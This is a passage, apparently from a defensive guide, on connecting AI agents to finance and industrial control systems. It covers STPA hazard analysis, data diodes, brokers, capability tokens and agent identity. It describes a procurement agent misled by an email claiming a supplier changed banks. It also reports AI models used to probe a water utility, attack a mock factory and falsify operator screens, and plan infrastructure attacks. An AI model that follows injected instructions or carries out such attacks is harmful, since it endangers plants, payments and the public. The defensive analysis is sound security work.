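"An attacker sends a false invoice" does not belong in the middle column, because it is only one cause of a hazard. A supplier's honest mistake could put the same payment in the queue. A further constraint is that if a wrong payment does enter the queue, someone must detect it and stop it before the bank releases the money.

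The finance director is at the top of the control structure, sets the agent's limits and can suspend its access. The agent is below and can approve payments, amend contracts and email suppliers. Drawing the feedback shows that the director can suspend the agent but would get no signal to do so, because there are no reviews after installation and the logs look normal during an attack.

The analysts then test each control action in all four ways, including those of the director.

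| Control action | Not given | Given when unsafe | Wrong time or order | Stops too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approves a payment | An undisputed invoice passes its due date | The bank details differ from the verified record | The goods have not yet arrived | Does not apply to a single command |
| Agent amends a contract | An old price stays in force after both sides agree a new one | No authorised person has approved the change | The supplier has already signed the earlier version | Does not apply to a single command |
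| Director suspends the agent's access | The agent is approving false invoices | Urgent payments are due and no clerk can take over | The bank has already released the money | Access returns before staff remove a compromised tool |

The circumstances matter because approving payments is the agent's job. Each unsafe action becomes a constraint on its controller, such as "the agent must not approve a payment if the bank details differ from the verified record".

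The fourth step is to work out why the agent might break that constraint. An email, which anyone could have sent, may have said that the supplier had changed banks, so the agent's process model now contains the new account. A compromised tool might have returned a false confirmation, or the agent might have confused two suppliers with similar names. In another scenario, the agent correctly puts a payment on hold, but the finance system has already sent the day's batch to the bank.

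An instruction in the agent's prompt would not reliably prevent any of these. A better design has the finance system reject payments to accounts outside the verified record and gives the agent no way to edit that record. Similarly, the agent could draft contract changes for a lawyer to enter, so it would not need write access to the contracts. The analysis can therefore end with a decision to leave out part of the connection.

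Doshi and colleagues take this approach further, using the example of an agent that reschedules meetings. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, even though there is no attacker. Doshi and colleagues turn the requirement to protect private details into a rule that software can check: no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. A program outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, allow it, ask the user, or require a further step such as notifying everyone at the meeting.

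The researchers tested these rules on a mathematical model of the system. Without the rules, an automated checker quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules in place, it checked every sequence up to a set length and found no leaks. However, the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a working agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels, so they would not protect a private appointment that a tool had marked as public.

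### The cost of the analysis

Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more, while taking less time and money. They are the method's leading advocates, and the evidence they cite is presentations at STPA workshops. Other researchers stress how much work it takes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At 15 minutes per scenario, that would take one analyst two 40-hour weeks.

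The quality of the result also depends on the analyst. Leveson and Thomas say that the four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but nobody can prove that an analyst has thought of every circumstance that would make an action unsafe. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that newcomers may get stuck on the scenarios and proposes a more formal procedure that would help reviewers find gaps.

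Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions, with people reviewing the results. But *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool and finds that it introduces hazards of its own, including a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Giving an AI tool a full map of a company's network also creates a new connection, which belongs in the inventory.

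There is little experience with STPA on AI agents so far, and its use on the most advanced AI systems began only recently, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). A full analysis would be excessive for an agent that reads a canteen menu. Leveson and Thomas say that an analysis can begin with one controller, one action and one process, so a small team could start with the action it fears most. For the procurement agent, that is probably payment approval.

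### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Taken literally, this rules out the procurement agent, even with the changes described above. But the agencies also recommend human approval for an agent's high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never did high-stakes work. Their advice makes more sense as a rule for the present than as a permanent limit, since they conclude that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, and put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

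Critics of such limits argue that organisations would lose useful applications of AI. For example, an agent that compares pump readings with repair records might identify a failing pump before it breaks. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues accept that advanced AI can make infrastructure operators substantially more efficient, though the uses their interviewees described were mostly office work such as drafting and research. One interviewee complained that a company with five-year planning cycles cannot move quickly enough to benefit from new technology.

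Cyber defence is a harder case. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with a statement on 24 July. It said that agents could become "a powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders" and encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI for defence. It gave no measurements of the benefit, and it repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses and require human approval for high-impact actions.

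Others worry more about delay. In SecurityBrief UK, the industry commentator Barlet argues that defenders could not keep up with attackers by patching before AI and certainly will not now. Companies that sell security products supply many such comments to the trade press. Barlet concludes that organisations should treat a breach as inevitable, which supports separating networks as much as it supports adding agents to them.

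Much of this disagreement depends on how much of the benefit requires write access. A pump usually wears out over weeks, so an agent can plan maintenance usefully from a weekly export or a one-way transfer, and the agencies' limit takes away little of the benefit. A defensive agent has to read sensitive security logs to be useful, and it may need to disconnect a computer within minutes, before an intruder spreads. The company may lose its network while the agent waits for a person's approval, but an agent that disconnects the wrong computer could halt a plant. A reasonable compromise would let the agent disconnect office laptops by itself and require approval before it disconnects anything that runs machinery.

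The word "task" in the agencies' rule is also a problem, because a low-risk task can come with high-risk access, as the gym booking did. Anyone applying the rule should assess the risk of the connection as well as the task.

### What bans achieve

Refusing a connection may not keep AI away from the data, because employees can use their own AI tools. The best evidence on this in critical infrastructure comes from Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists from 27 organisations. Ten of these were in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications.

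Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations described unapproved AI use as common. One estimated that close to 80 or 90 per cent of people did it. Staff, including some administrators with elevated permissions, mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations or get help with code. They had put engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions into these tools. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Participants described the consequences as mostly minor, although one reported a privacy breach involving personal information in code.

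The only organisation that reported no unapproved use had blocked such tools early and comprehensively, and attributed this to the block. This is some evidence that a ban can work. But a block on the company's network removes the easiest way to notice AI use, and nobody checked whether staff had switched to their phones. Participants at other organisations expected staff to do this. One said that after a ban "we can't see it at all", and another noted that anyone can photograph a screen.

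Many organisations therefore offered an approved tool, most often Microsoft Copilot, and some blocked public chatbots only after doing so. Participants thought this reduced unapproved use, but some employees continued because they had formed the habit before the approved tool arrived, and others because it lacked features they wanted. Most organisations preferred monitoring and training to strict blocking.

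The study can't show which policy works best. Only one organisation had a comprehensive early ban, which is too few for a comparison. The study also relied on what senior people knew and were willing to share, so it may have missed front-line habits. The researchers chose their sample to understand how organisations handle the problem, and do not claim it is statistically representative.

It also offers little evidence about bans on agents. Participants reported no unapproved agents, and several were firm about it. That may have been true when the interviews ended in April 2026, but an agent working in an employee's browser session looks much like the employee, so managers could easily overlook it.

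## Designing the link between AI and industrial control systems

An organisation connecting AI to a plant must choose where the AI will run and which way data will travel. These choices matter more than they would in an office because many industrial controllers execute any command they receive. Nobody can send a command through a link that carries data only outwards, but if the link also carries data inwards, the plant relies on the checks along the path to block unauthorised commands.

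The main official advice, which is voluntary, is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the national cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, wrote it with seven partner agencies. NSA (2025), the American signals intelligence agency and one of the partners, announced it on 3 December. The agencies advise operators to push data out of the plant, give AI no standing access to the plant, and limit what AI can control without a person involved. They also say operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and should not leave safety decisions to language models.

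### The Purdue model and the AI used at each level

The layers of an industrial network usually follow the Purdue model, which the nine agencies use to show where different kinds of AI fit.

| Level | What it contains | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | None directly; the sensors supply data for models elsewhere |
| 1 | Controllers for one machine or line | Small, already trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
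| 2 | Operator screens and supervisory software for one process | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert an operator |
| 3 | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, often working on exported plant data |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models, which learn from past readings to estimate something specific, such as the chance that a bearing will fail. Language models usually run at levels 4 and 5. One reason is that a control loop may have to respond within a fraction of a second. Another is that a language model's output is partly random, which is undesirable in a valve controller.

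A small model inside a level 1 controller needs no live connection to the outside, although someone has to bring in its updates. A plant can therefore sometimes get faster fault detection without a new link to the office network.

Some new devices have built-in AI that needs the internet, so a machine at level 1 may connect directly to the vendor's computers, bypassing the levels in between. The nine agencies advise buyers to ask whether a product can work without continuous access to the vendor's cloud, and to insist on being able to turn off its AI features.

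### One-way transfer and the data diode

Engineers can make a transfer one-way in software by using a protocol that needs no reply and setting a firewall to refuse incoming traffic. This is inexpensive, but one wrong setting can reopen the return path. A data diode prevents this because its hardware can carry signals in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at the plant end and only a detector at the other.

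A data diode carries data in only one direction, so the receiving side cannot send the confirmation that most office software expects. The diode therefore needs a program on each side, one to send the plant's data without waiting for an answer and one to pass it on in the usual way. If one message in 1,000 goes missing and losses are independent, sending everything twice reduces the loss to one in a million but doubles the traffic. Numbering the messages lets the receiver detect a gap, but it cannot request the missing reading.

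A data diode adds little delay. Its main drawback is that nobody outside can use it to change a setting, request an extra measurement or repair a fault.

Some organisations try to recover those functions with a second diode pointing inwards. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), produced by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with international partners, advises against this design. The two diodes together form a two-way link, and because a diode controls the direction of data but does not check its content, software on the plant side has to process whatever comes in. If a plant must accept data from outside, NCSC recommends at least having hardware verify the data's structure before any plant-side software reads it.

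### A broker in a buffer zone

A diode alone does not let anyone query the data, so a plant can add a buffer zone, also called a demilitarised zone or DMZ, a separate network between the plant and the office. NCSC recommends copying the plant's historian into this zone by one-way transfer. An AI system on the office side then queries the copy through a programming interface that checks the requester's identity.

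An attacker who takes over the AI system could read everything in the copy, and might falsify it, but could not reach the original. However, the AI receives slightly older data and only the readings that someone chose to copy. The organisation also has another server to keep up to date.

Many buffer zones have no data diode and usually rely on a rule that the plant must start every connection. This stops outside machines from connecting uninvited, but replies normally come back over the same connection, and a compromised server could send something harmful in one. An "outbound-only" connection is therefore not the same as a "one-way" connection, and buyers should ask suppliers which they are offering.

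A broker can also relay requests to live equipment, which concentrates control in one place. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes tests in which the consulting firm Booz Allen let AI models attack a mock factory in its laboratory. One model found a gateway with open, authenticated sessions to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Whoever controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 devices and falsify the operators' screens at the same time.

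Operators can reduce this danger with a filter that reads each message and passes only requests for data, not commands. If the traffic is encrypted, the filter has to decrypt it first, so it becomes a valuable target too.

### A supervised remote session

Some jobs need a live connection into the plant, such as a vendor's engineer diagnosing a fault. CISA and four other US departments and agencies cover this kind of access in *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (29 April 2026). Zero trust means giving no user or device access merely because it is inside the network, and designing as if an intruder has already got in. The agencies warn that copying office security methods wholesale into operational technology is neither reasonable nor feasible, because a security check that delays an operator in an emergency can cause an accident.

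The recommended route for remote users is a jump host, a well-protected computer in the buffer zone that serves as their only entrance. It requires a second proof of identity, opens the connection for a limited time and records the session. It also puts a login check in front of old equipment that has none.

CISA wrote this advice with human users in mind, but an AI agent could work through the same host. If the connection opens for two hours a week, it is closed almost 99% of the time, which gives outside attackers far fewer opportunities. But an agent can do a lot in two hours. In one Booz Allen run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. A supervisor might not notice in time, and a recording only helps afterwards. The account used for the session should therefore be read-only unless the job requires making changes.

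CISA also advises plants to keep the login system for their industrial controls separate from the one for their office network, so that a stolen office password does not work on a controller. An AI agent that holds credentials for both removes this protection.

### Direct write access

Letting the AI send commands directly to the machinery gives the most functionality and the shortest delay. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that responds to intrusions in an industrial network. It trained on 14 days of traffic, and it reads six packet counts before deciding whether to reboot a live process. Such an agent could act before a person had opened the alert, but it would have very little information, since packet counts do not show the physical state of the process, such as what is in a tank.

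Official advice differs slightly on whether AI should be allowed to control industrial equipment. The nine agencies accept some active control by AI but want people involved, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. NCSC is stricter about monitoring and analytics systems, which it thinks should only observe and never issue commands. The stricter rule is the better default because a system that forecasts wear, for example, doesn't need to move a valve. If the system can't move valves, a fault or intrusion in it can't move them either.

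Where direct control is worth having, the equipment should enforce the limits. For example, if an agent adjusts a pump's speed, the pump's controller could accept only speeds between 40% and 60% of maximum, and only small changes each minute, whatever the agent requested. Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for systems with restricted authority and connectivity, a way to reverse changes, and human approval for some changes.

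The Booz Allen tests offer some support for such limits. In one run, a local setting on a motor blocked a remote start, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. But the models often switched methods or found another route, so a single limit is not enough. A plant's safety system, which shuts a process down when it becomes dangerous, should be on a separate network that the AI cannot reach. The nine agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can invent plausible false information.

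| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Cost in delay and function |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way transfer through a diode | Any command sent over the link | Leaks of exported data; bad advice | Little delay; no remote changes or repairs |
| Broker with a copied historian | Direct contact between the AI and the plant | Misuse or falsification of the copy | Slightly old data; only the copied readings |
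| Supervised remote session | Access outside the agreed time | Everything the account can do during the session | Waiting for approval; a supervisor's time |
| Direct write access | Only what the equipment itself refuses | Harmful commands within those limits | Almost none |

An organisation can combine designs, for example by using a diode for everyday data and opening a supervised session twice a year for maintenance. The diode's guarantee doesn't apply during those sessions, so any assessment of the plant has to cover both the diode and the sessions.

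### Falling back to conventional or manual operation

Any link can fail, and operators may have to cut it during an attack. The nine agencies therefore want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set minimum performance levels for the AI in advance, so that the plant stops relying on it when it falls below them.

Running a plant by hand can be hard because people lose skills they do not practise. A crew that has followed an AI's pump schedule for three years may no longer remember how to set one. The NCSC asks for a clear, tested procedure for working by hand, and for planners to check whether the failure of a business system could stop the plant.

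Utilities needed to be able to operate manually in July 2026, when hackers attacked water systems in several American states. Lyngaas (2026), in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, reports that some utilities took their systems offline and switched to manual operation, while others told customers to boil their water.

Manual operation also depends on knowing the true state of the plant. In the Booz Allen laboratory, a model replaced the operators' display with its own, so a crew relying on that screen would not have known what the plant was actually doing. An unnetworked pressure gauge on the pipe would still give a correct reading.

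The choice of link affects how much a plant loses when it cuts itself off. On a site without internal divisions, staff may have to disconnect everything. NCSC notes that a site with a diode may be able to close every other connection and keep sending data out, so engineers elsewhere can still monitor the process. CISA adds that operators need an emergency way to bypass the usual access checks. NCSC wants any use of an emergency account to trigger the highest level of alarm.

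### The generator case

The nine agencies describe a fictional organisation that is considering AI for maintaining an industrial generator. The system must warn of a likely failure 30 days in advance and rarely raise false alarms, and data collection must not push network use above 80% of bandwidth. The project succeeds if it reduces downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and improves overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. The agencies don't go beyond these requirements, but the figures are enough to choose a link.

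The 30-day warning period matters most for the design of the link, because a forecast that far ahead does not need a fast connection. A daily export would use up at most one day, or about 3% of the warning period. A weekly export could use up 23%, which is harder to justify. The agencies also ask for near-real-time processing, which a data diode can support because it adds little delay. The diode also removes the return path. The task does not require the AI to send commands, so there is no reason to pay for a two-way link or accept its risk.

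The bandwidth limit affects what to send. It presumably covers all traffic on the network, because control messages have to get through as well. If the network can carry 10 megabits a second, the limit is 8, and existing traffic that peaks at 6 leaves 2 for the new data. A generator with ten vibration sensors, each taking 10,000 readings a second at 16 bits per reading, produces 1.6 megabits a second, so the network has room for data from one generator but not two. A small computer beside each generator could summarise the readings and send a hundredth of the data, though the summary might omit the faint early pattern that the model needs.

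A suitable design would work as follows:

1. Sensors send their readings to the plant's historian, as they did before.
2. A diode copies the selected readings to a second historian in the buffer zone.
3. The model runs on the office side and reads from the copy. It has no login for the plant.
4. Its forecast goes to a maintenance planner, who raises a work order through the normal process.
5. An engineer checks the generator with a separate instrument before anyone schedules a repair.
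6. If the data stops or the forecasts become unreliable, the planner returns to the old maintenance calendar.

The generator's existing protection stays in place throughout and shuts the machine down if it overheats, whatever the forecast was.

The agencies also suggest that operators should ideally see the AI's performance on their existing screens, but those screens are inside the plant, and the diode in this design stops the forecast from being sent back in. A separate control-room display, connected only to the office network, would solve this, but operators would have one more screen to watch.

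False alarms will mostly determine whether the project reaches its 25% target. Suppose the organisation has 20 generators, each fails once every two years, and each failure causes 40 hours of downtime. The ten failures a year then cause 400 hours of downtime, so the target is to save 100 hours. If the model predicts all ten failures and each planned repair takes 10 hours, the organisation saves 300 hours.

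However, a model that checks every generator daily makes 7,300 checks a year. About 300 of them fall within the 30 days before a failure. If 1% of the other 7,000 produce a false alarm, staff receive 70 false alarms a year, or seven for every real failure. Shutting a generator down for five hours to investigate each one would add 350 hours of downtime, leaving the total 50 hours higher than without the AI. To meet the target, the false-alarm rate would have to stay below about 0.57%. Checking generators with a handheld sensor while they are running would avoid most of the downtime from false alarms. These inputs are invented, but any organisation could repeat the calculation with its own.

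### What a one-way link cannot stop

The diode prevents the AI from sending commands to the generator, but the AI's forecast can still affect the plant through an engineer who acts on it. If the forecast is wrong, the engineer may replace a sound part or leave a failing one in place. The agencies' case mentions only premature replacement, although a missed failure would probably cost more.

Attackers have falsified engineering results before. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes fast16, a piece of sabotage software whose main components date from 2005. It spread through Windows networks and altered the results of engineering simulations, including calculations relevant to nuclear weapons, while showing the engineers no sign of a problem. It never touched any machinery, so a diode between those computers and a plant would have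 made no difference. Protecting against false advice takes an independent check, such as the engineer's own instrument in the fifth step above.

A model can also become less accurate without an attack. This is called model drift, and it happens when the plant changes but the model still reflects the old conditions. For example, if a generator that used to run steadily starts and stops twice a day, its normal vibration changes, and the model may raise constant alarms or miss a real fault. Every reading that crosses the diode is correct, so a security check would not detect the drift. The nine agencies suggest tracking the forecasts statistically and investigating when they move outside their usual range.

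The exported data is also at risk. The agencies distinguish engineering documents, such as network diagrams and control logic, from measurements such as temperature and pressure. The documents stay useful to an attacker for years. Measurements usually lose their value quickly, but if a company trains a model on them, the model may retain some of the information for much longer.

Help Net Security describes an attack on an Israeli food producer, taken from a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky. An intruder opened valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. It was easy to send the command but difficult to know which valves would cause the damage. Kaspersky's researchers describe many other recent attempts as timid, lazy or clumsy. The review also covers malware for Israeli water plants, but its developers never finished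 the function meant to cause harm.

A full export of plant documents could give such attackers the knowledge they lack and are already looking for. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports findings by Dragos, an industrial security company, that several groups have been copying configuration files and alarm data from the plants they enter. The generator's model needs vibration and temperature readings, and perhaps repair records, but no network diagram, so the export can omit the diagram without affecting the model.

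### AI in attacks on industrial systems, 2025–2026

Cyberattacks that affect a physical process are still rare. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection against them, counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. There have been several serious ones in 2026. AI companies' models have been used in attempted attacks and laboratory tests, but so far these cases are separate from the serious attacks.

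| Case | Effect on a physical process | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli food producer | Compressors destroyed | None |
| Water utilities in at least seven US states | Lost pressure and flooding | None publicly attributed |
| Gas-turbine plant in the UK | Four days offline | None publicly attributed |
| Water utility in Monterrey, Mexico | None found | Helped an intruder look for a way into OT |
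| Booz Allen's laboratory | A robotic arm moved, with human approval | Planned and carried out the attack |
| Frenos's simulations | None | Wrote attack plans |

Help Net Security reports that nobody has publicly attributed any of the American or British incidents to AI. *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (Jones, 2026) reports that investigators suspect groups linked to Iran of carrying out the attacks on US water systems.

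The Monterrey case is the best-documented attempt. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials in late February 2026. The intruder had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. SecurityWeek dates the attack on Monterrey's water utility to January.

According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified a gateway to a water utility's operational technology (OT) as a potentially critical target without the intruder pointing it out. The attacker also used AI to write a 17,000-line program for stealing credentials and moving through the network. The attempt to enter the OT systems failed, and Dragos found no evidence that control systems were compromised. The models made the attacker's work faster,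 but they used publicly known methods and invented no new kind of industrial attack.

InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) dates Booz Allen's laboratory study to 6 October and describes its findings as preliminary. The firm told two leading models, which it did not name, little beyond the boundaries of the network, and they achieved all eight of its goals. They mostly relied on default passwords and on the devices' own protocols, which often perform no checks. These weaknesses help explain the result and give plant owners something to fix. A person approved each exploit and each physical action, so the tests do not show what the models would have done alone. Firewalls and segmentation slowed or blocked some steps.

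Other tests covered only planning. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes 16,980 tests that the security company Frenos ran on ten models. The three best models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download). Frenos acknowledged that the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker did not have. It also gave the models information about the target that a real attacker would first have to steal.

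All of these cases involve attackers' AI, and none of the reports describes damage caused by an AI system that a plant's owner had connected. That is mildly reassuring, but investigators might not recognise such a case, because many OT devices keep few records. The nine agencies recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator who finds a wrong command may be unable to tell whether an engineer or the AI sent it.

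## Giving an AI agent an identity and limited permissions

Giving an AI system its own identity makes the system easier to investigate and lets an organisation decide what it may do. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity to which a computer grants authorisations, and described it as the unit of accountability. The paper is also the classic source of the principle of least privilege, which limits the damage from a programming error, a malicious program or an intruder with a stolen password, because each can do only what the identity allows.

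Least privilege limits a program to the access it needs, but the program can still use that access on behalf of the wrong person.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a file in the system directory SYSX, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there.

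Tymshare's billing records were in a directory where the compiler had permission to write to any file. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The customer had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the customer's. The compiler overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

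It was hard to say which part was at fault. The code that saved debugging information was correct when it was written, and became unsafe only when somebody later gave the compiler access to SYSX. The compiler couldn't always refuse to write to SYSX, because some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. A list of forbidden names would have needed updating whenever anyone added a sensitive file.

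Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and no way to state which one it was using. The engineers added a command that let it choose, which worked for this case. But some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and the system also had permissions that did not concern files. By the time Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained 14 "ands" and "ors".

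An AI agent can make the same mistake. Suppose the procurement agent from earlier sections keeps a ledger of which department pays for each order, and ordinary employees cannot edit it. An employee asks the agent to produce a delivery report and save it at the ledger's location. The document store checks the agent's account, which has permission to write to the ledger, and replaces the ledger with the report.

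Hardy's customer had to know the exact name of the billing file, but the employee might only have to ask the agent to save the report "wherever the charges are kept", because the agent can find the location itself. Unlike the compiler, the model may detect the problem and refuse, but nobody can rely on it to refuse every time.

### Authority that comes with the request

The compiler's access to SYSX is an example of ambient authority, which a program holds at all times and can use without specifying why. Most office systems use ambient authority. Each file or record has an access control list of the principals allowed to use it, and the system checks the program's identity against that list.

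The alternative is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" proving that whoever presents it may use a particular object. A capability identifies the object and authorises its use. Under Hardy's solution, the compiler would have one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. The compiler would use the customer's capability to write the debugging information. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it to supply, so they could not make the compiler write to it just by giving its name.

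The employee's request to the procurement agent would include permission to write to one folder that the employee already controls. The agent would have to save the report there, and its own permission for the ledger would not apply.

Capabilities alone do not make an agent safe. A compiler's code fixes which capability it uses for statistics and which for debugging, whereas an agent's model chooses between capabilities as it runs. An agent that legitimately has permission to read a contract and email a supplier can still send the contract to the supplier. Starting a separate session for each job, with only that job's permissions, is therefore better than letting one session accumulate them.

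Access tokens also need protection. A model may repeat anything in its input, so the surrounding software should hold the actual token and give the model only a label such as "invoice A". Many tokens work for anyone who presents them. Binding a token to a secret key held by the agent's software makes a stolen copy much less useful.

Hardy worked for Key Logic, which built and patented parts of a capability-based operating system, so he had a commercial interest in the idea. He reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, but warned that adding capabilities to a traditional system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches. Most organisations connecting an agent today would be adding capabilities to a traditional system, because their finance and email systems already use access lists. They can still get much of the benefit by issuing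 narrow tokens for individual requests.

### Whose identity the agent uses

An example company has 30,000 invoices and 12 clerks, each responsible for 2,500. One of the clerks, Maria, asks an AI agent to put invoice 4071 on hold and tell the supplier, because part of the delivery is missing.

The simplest arrangement is to run the agent in Maria's own login session. It then cannot open another clerk's invoices, so a colleague could not use it to get around her limits. But it can also approve payments, read her email and open her personnel file, none of which this task requires. Maria's employer gave her that access assuming that a person would use it, at a person's speed. The logs record everything under Maria's name, including actions she knew nothing about.

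A service account shared by several programs removes the need to borrow an employee's login. However, it needs access to all 30,000 invoices because it serves every clerk, and anyone who can give instructions to one of the programs may be able to use that access. The owner often postpones changing the account's key because every program that uses it would stop working. If something goes wrong, the logs may not show which program was responsible.

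The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own keys or certificates. The owner can then disable one agent without stopping the others. The agencies also recommend that organisations keep a register of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any that are not on it.

Giving the agent its own identity does not by itself solve Hardy's problem. If the procurement agent has standing permission to hold any invoice, a clerk could use the agent to hold someone else's invoice. The finance system therefore needs to check who is acting and for whom, and allow only actions permitted to both. Suppose Maria can read, hold and pay 2,500 invoices, and the agent can read and hold all 30,000 but pay none. When the agent works for Maria, it can only read and hold her 2,500. A document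 store can use the same information to filter out material that Maria may not see.

### The scope and lifetime of a token

Even 2,500 invoices are far more than Maria's request needs. A token for this request could permit the agent only to read and hold invoice 4071. If the agent confused 4071 with 4017, the finance system would reject the command.

A token restricted in one respect can still give broad access. For example, a hosting service might have three environments (development, testing and live), with 40 resources in each and 25 operations that a program can perform on each resource. An unrestricted token would permit 3 × 40 × 25 = 3,000 combinations. Restricting it to one environment would still leave 1,000, including deleting every database there. If a service offers "scoped tokens", a buyer should ask whether the scope covers environments, resources and operations, or only one of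 them.

The lifetime of a token determines how long a thief can use it. A token issued just for Maria's request is valid for five minutes, compared with 90 days for a longer-lasting key. The six agencies advise replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them.

Short token lifetimes give little protection against the agent's own mistakes, because an agent can do serious damage within seconds. They also fail if an intruder controls the agent and can keep requesting new tokens. The service that issues tokens should therefore require evidence of a current request from Maria, as well as proof of the agent's identity.

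### A check at start-up or at every call

Suppose the agent starts work at nine and Maria moves to another department at eleven. If the finance system checked her permissions only when the agent started, the agent can keep using them until somebody restarts it, which may not happen for weeks. The customer-support agent described earlier had this weakness.

The agencies recommend that a central service decide on each request as it arrives. They also want agents to provide fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call. If a task involves 200 calls and each check takes 20 milliseconds, the checks add four seconds. A failure of the central service is more serious than this delay, because every agent has to stop until the service recovers.

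Some systems avoid the central service by writing the permissions into a signed token. The finance system can verify the signature itself, which is faster and works during an outage, but if Maria moves, it will accept her old permissions until the token expires. A short token lifetime can make up for less frequent checks, since her old permissions last at most five more minutes with a five-minute token.

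Neither method checks whether an action is sensible. If Maria asks the agent to place the wrong invoice on hold, the action will still pass every check.

### Passing authority to a second agent

The procurement agent still has to tell the supplier about the hold, and the company uses a separate agent for email. The easiest method is for the procurement agent to pass its own token to the email agent. The email agent could then change the invoice, although it only needs to send a message, and the finance system would log any change it made under the procurement agent's name.

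A better design issues a new token that permits one message to the supplier's verified address. The new token should expire no later than the original, and cancelling the original should cancel the new one too. It should also record the chain from Maria to the procurement agent to the email agent, so that an investigator can trace the message back to her request.

Saltzer and Schroeder use the term propagation for one principal authorising another. Each step may be reasonable, but the owner can lose track of who ends up with access. The six agencies say that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should delegate without approval only if the grant has an expiry time and the chain of delegation is recorded. The agencies also suggest using separate agents to plan, read and act. An agent that reads incoming email would then have no authority to change an invoice, whatever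 the email contained.

The table compares what could go wrong with Maria's request under each design. The lifetimes are examples.

| Design | What a stolen credential opens | For how long | What a mistaken action could affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's login | Her 2,500 invoices, payments, email and personnel file | Until the session ends, perhaps 8 hours | Anything her login opens |
| Shared service account | All 30,000 invoices and anything else the programs need | Until somebody changes the key | Anything the account can change |
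| Agent's own identity, with standing access | Reading and holding all 30,000 invoices | 90 days | A hold on any invoice |
| Agent's identity combined with Maria's | Reading and holding her 2,500 invoices | 1 hour | A hold on any of her invoices |
| Token for this request | Reading and holding invoice 4071 | 5 minutes | A wrongly placed hold on invoice 4071 |

The last design takes the most work. The company needs a service that issues tokens and a finance system that can enforce permissions for a single invoice, which many older systems cannot do. With an older system, a small program in front of it could check each token and pass on only permitted commands. That program would have broad access, so it would need the most careful protection.

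### Standards for agent identity and authorisation

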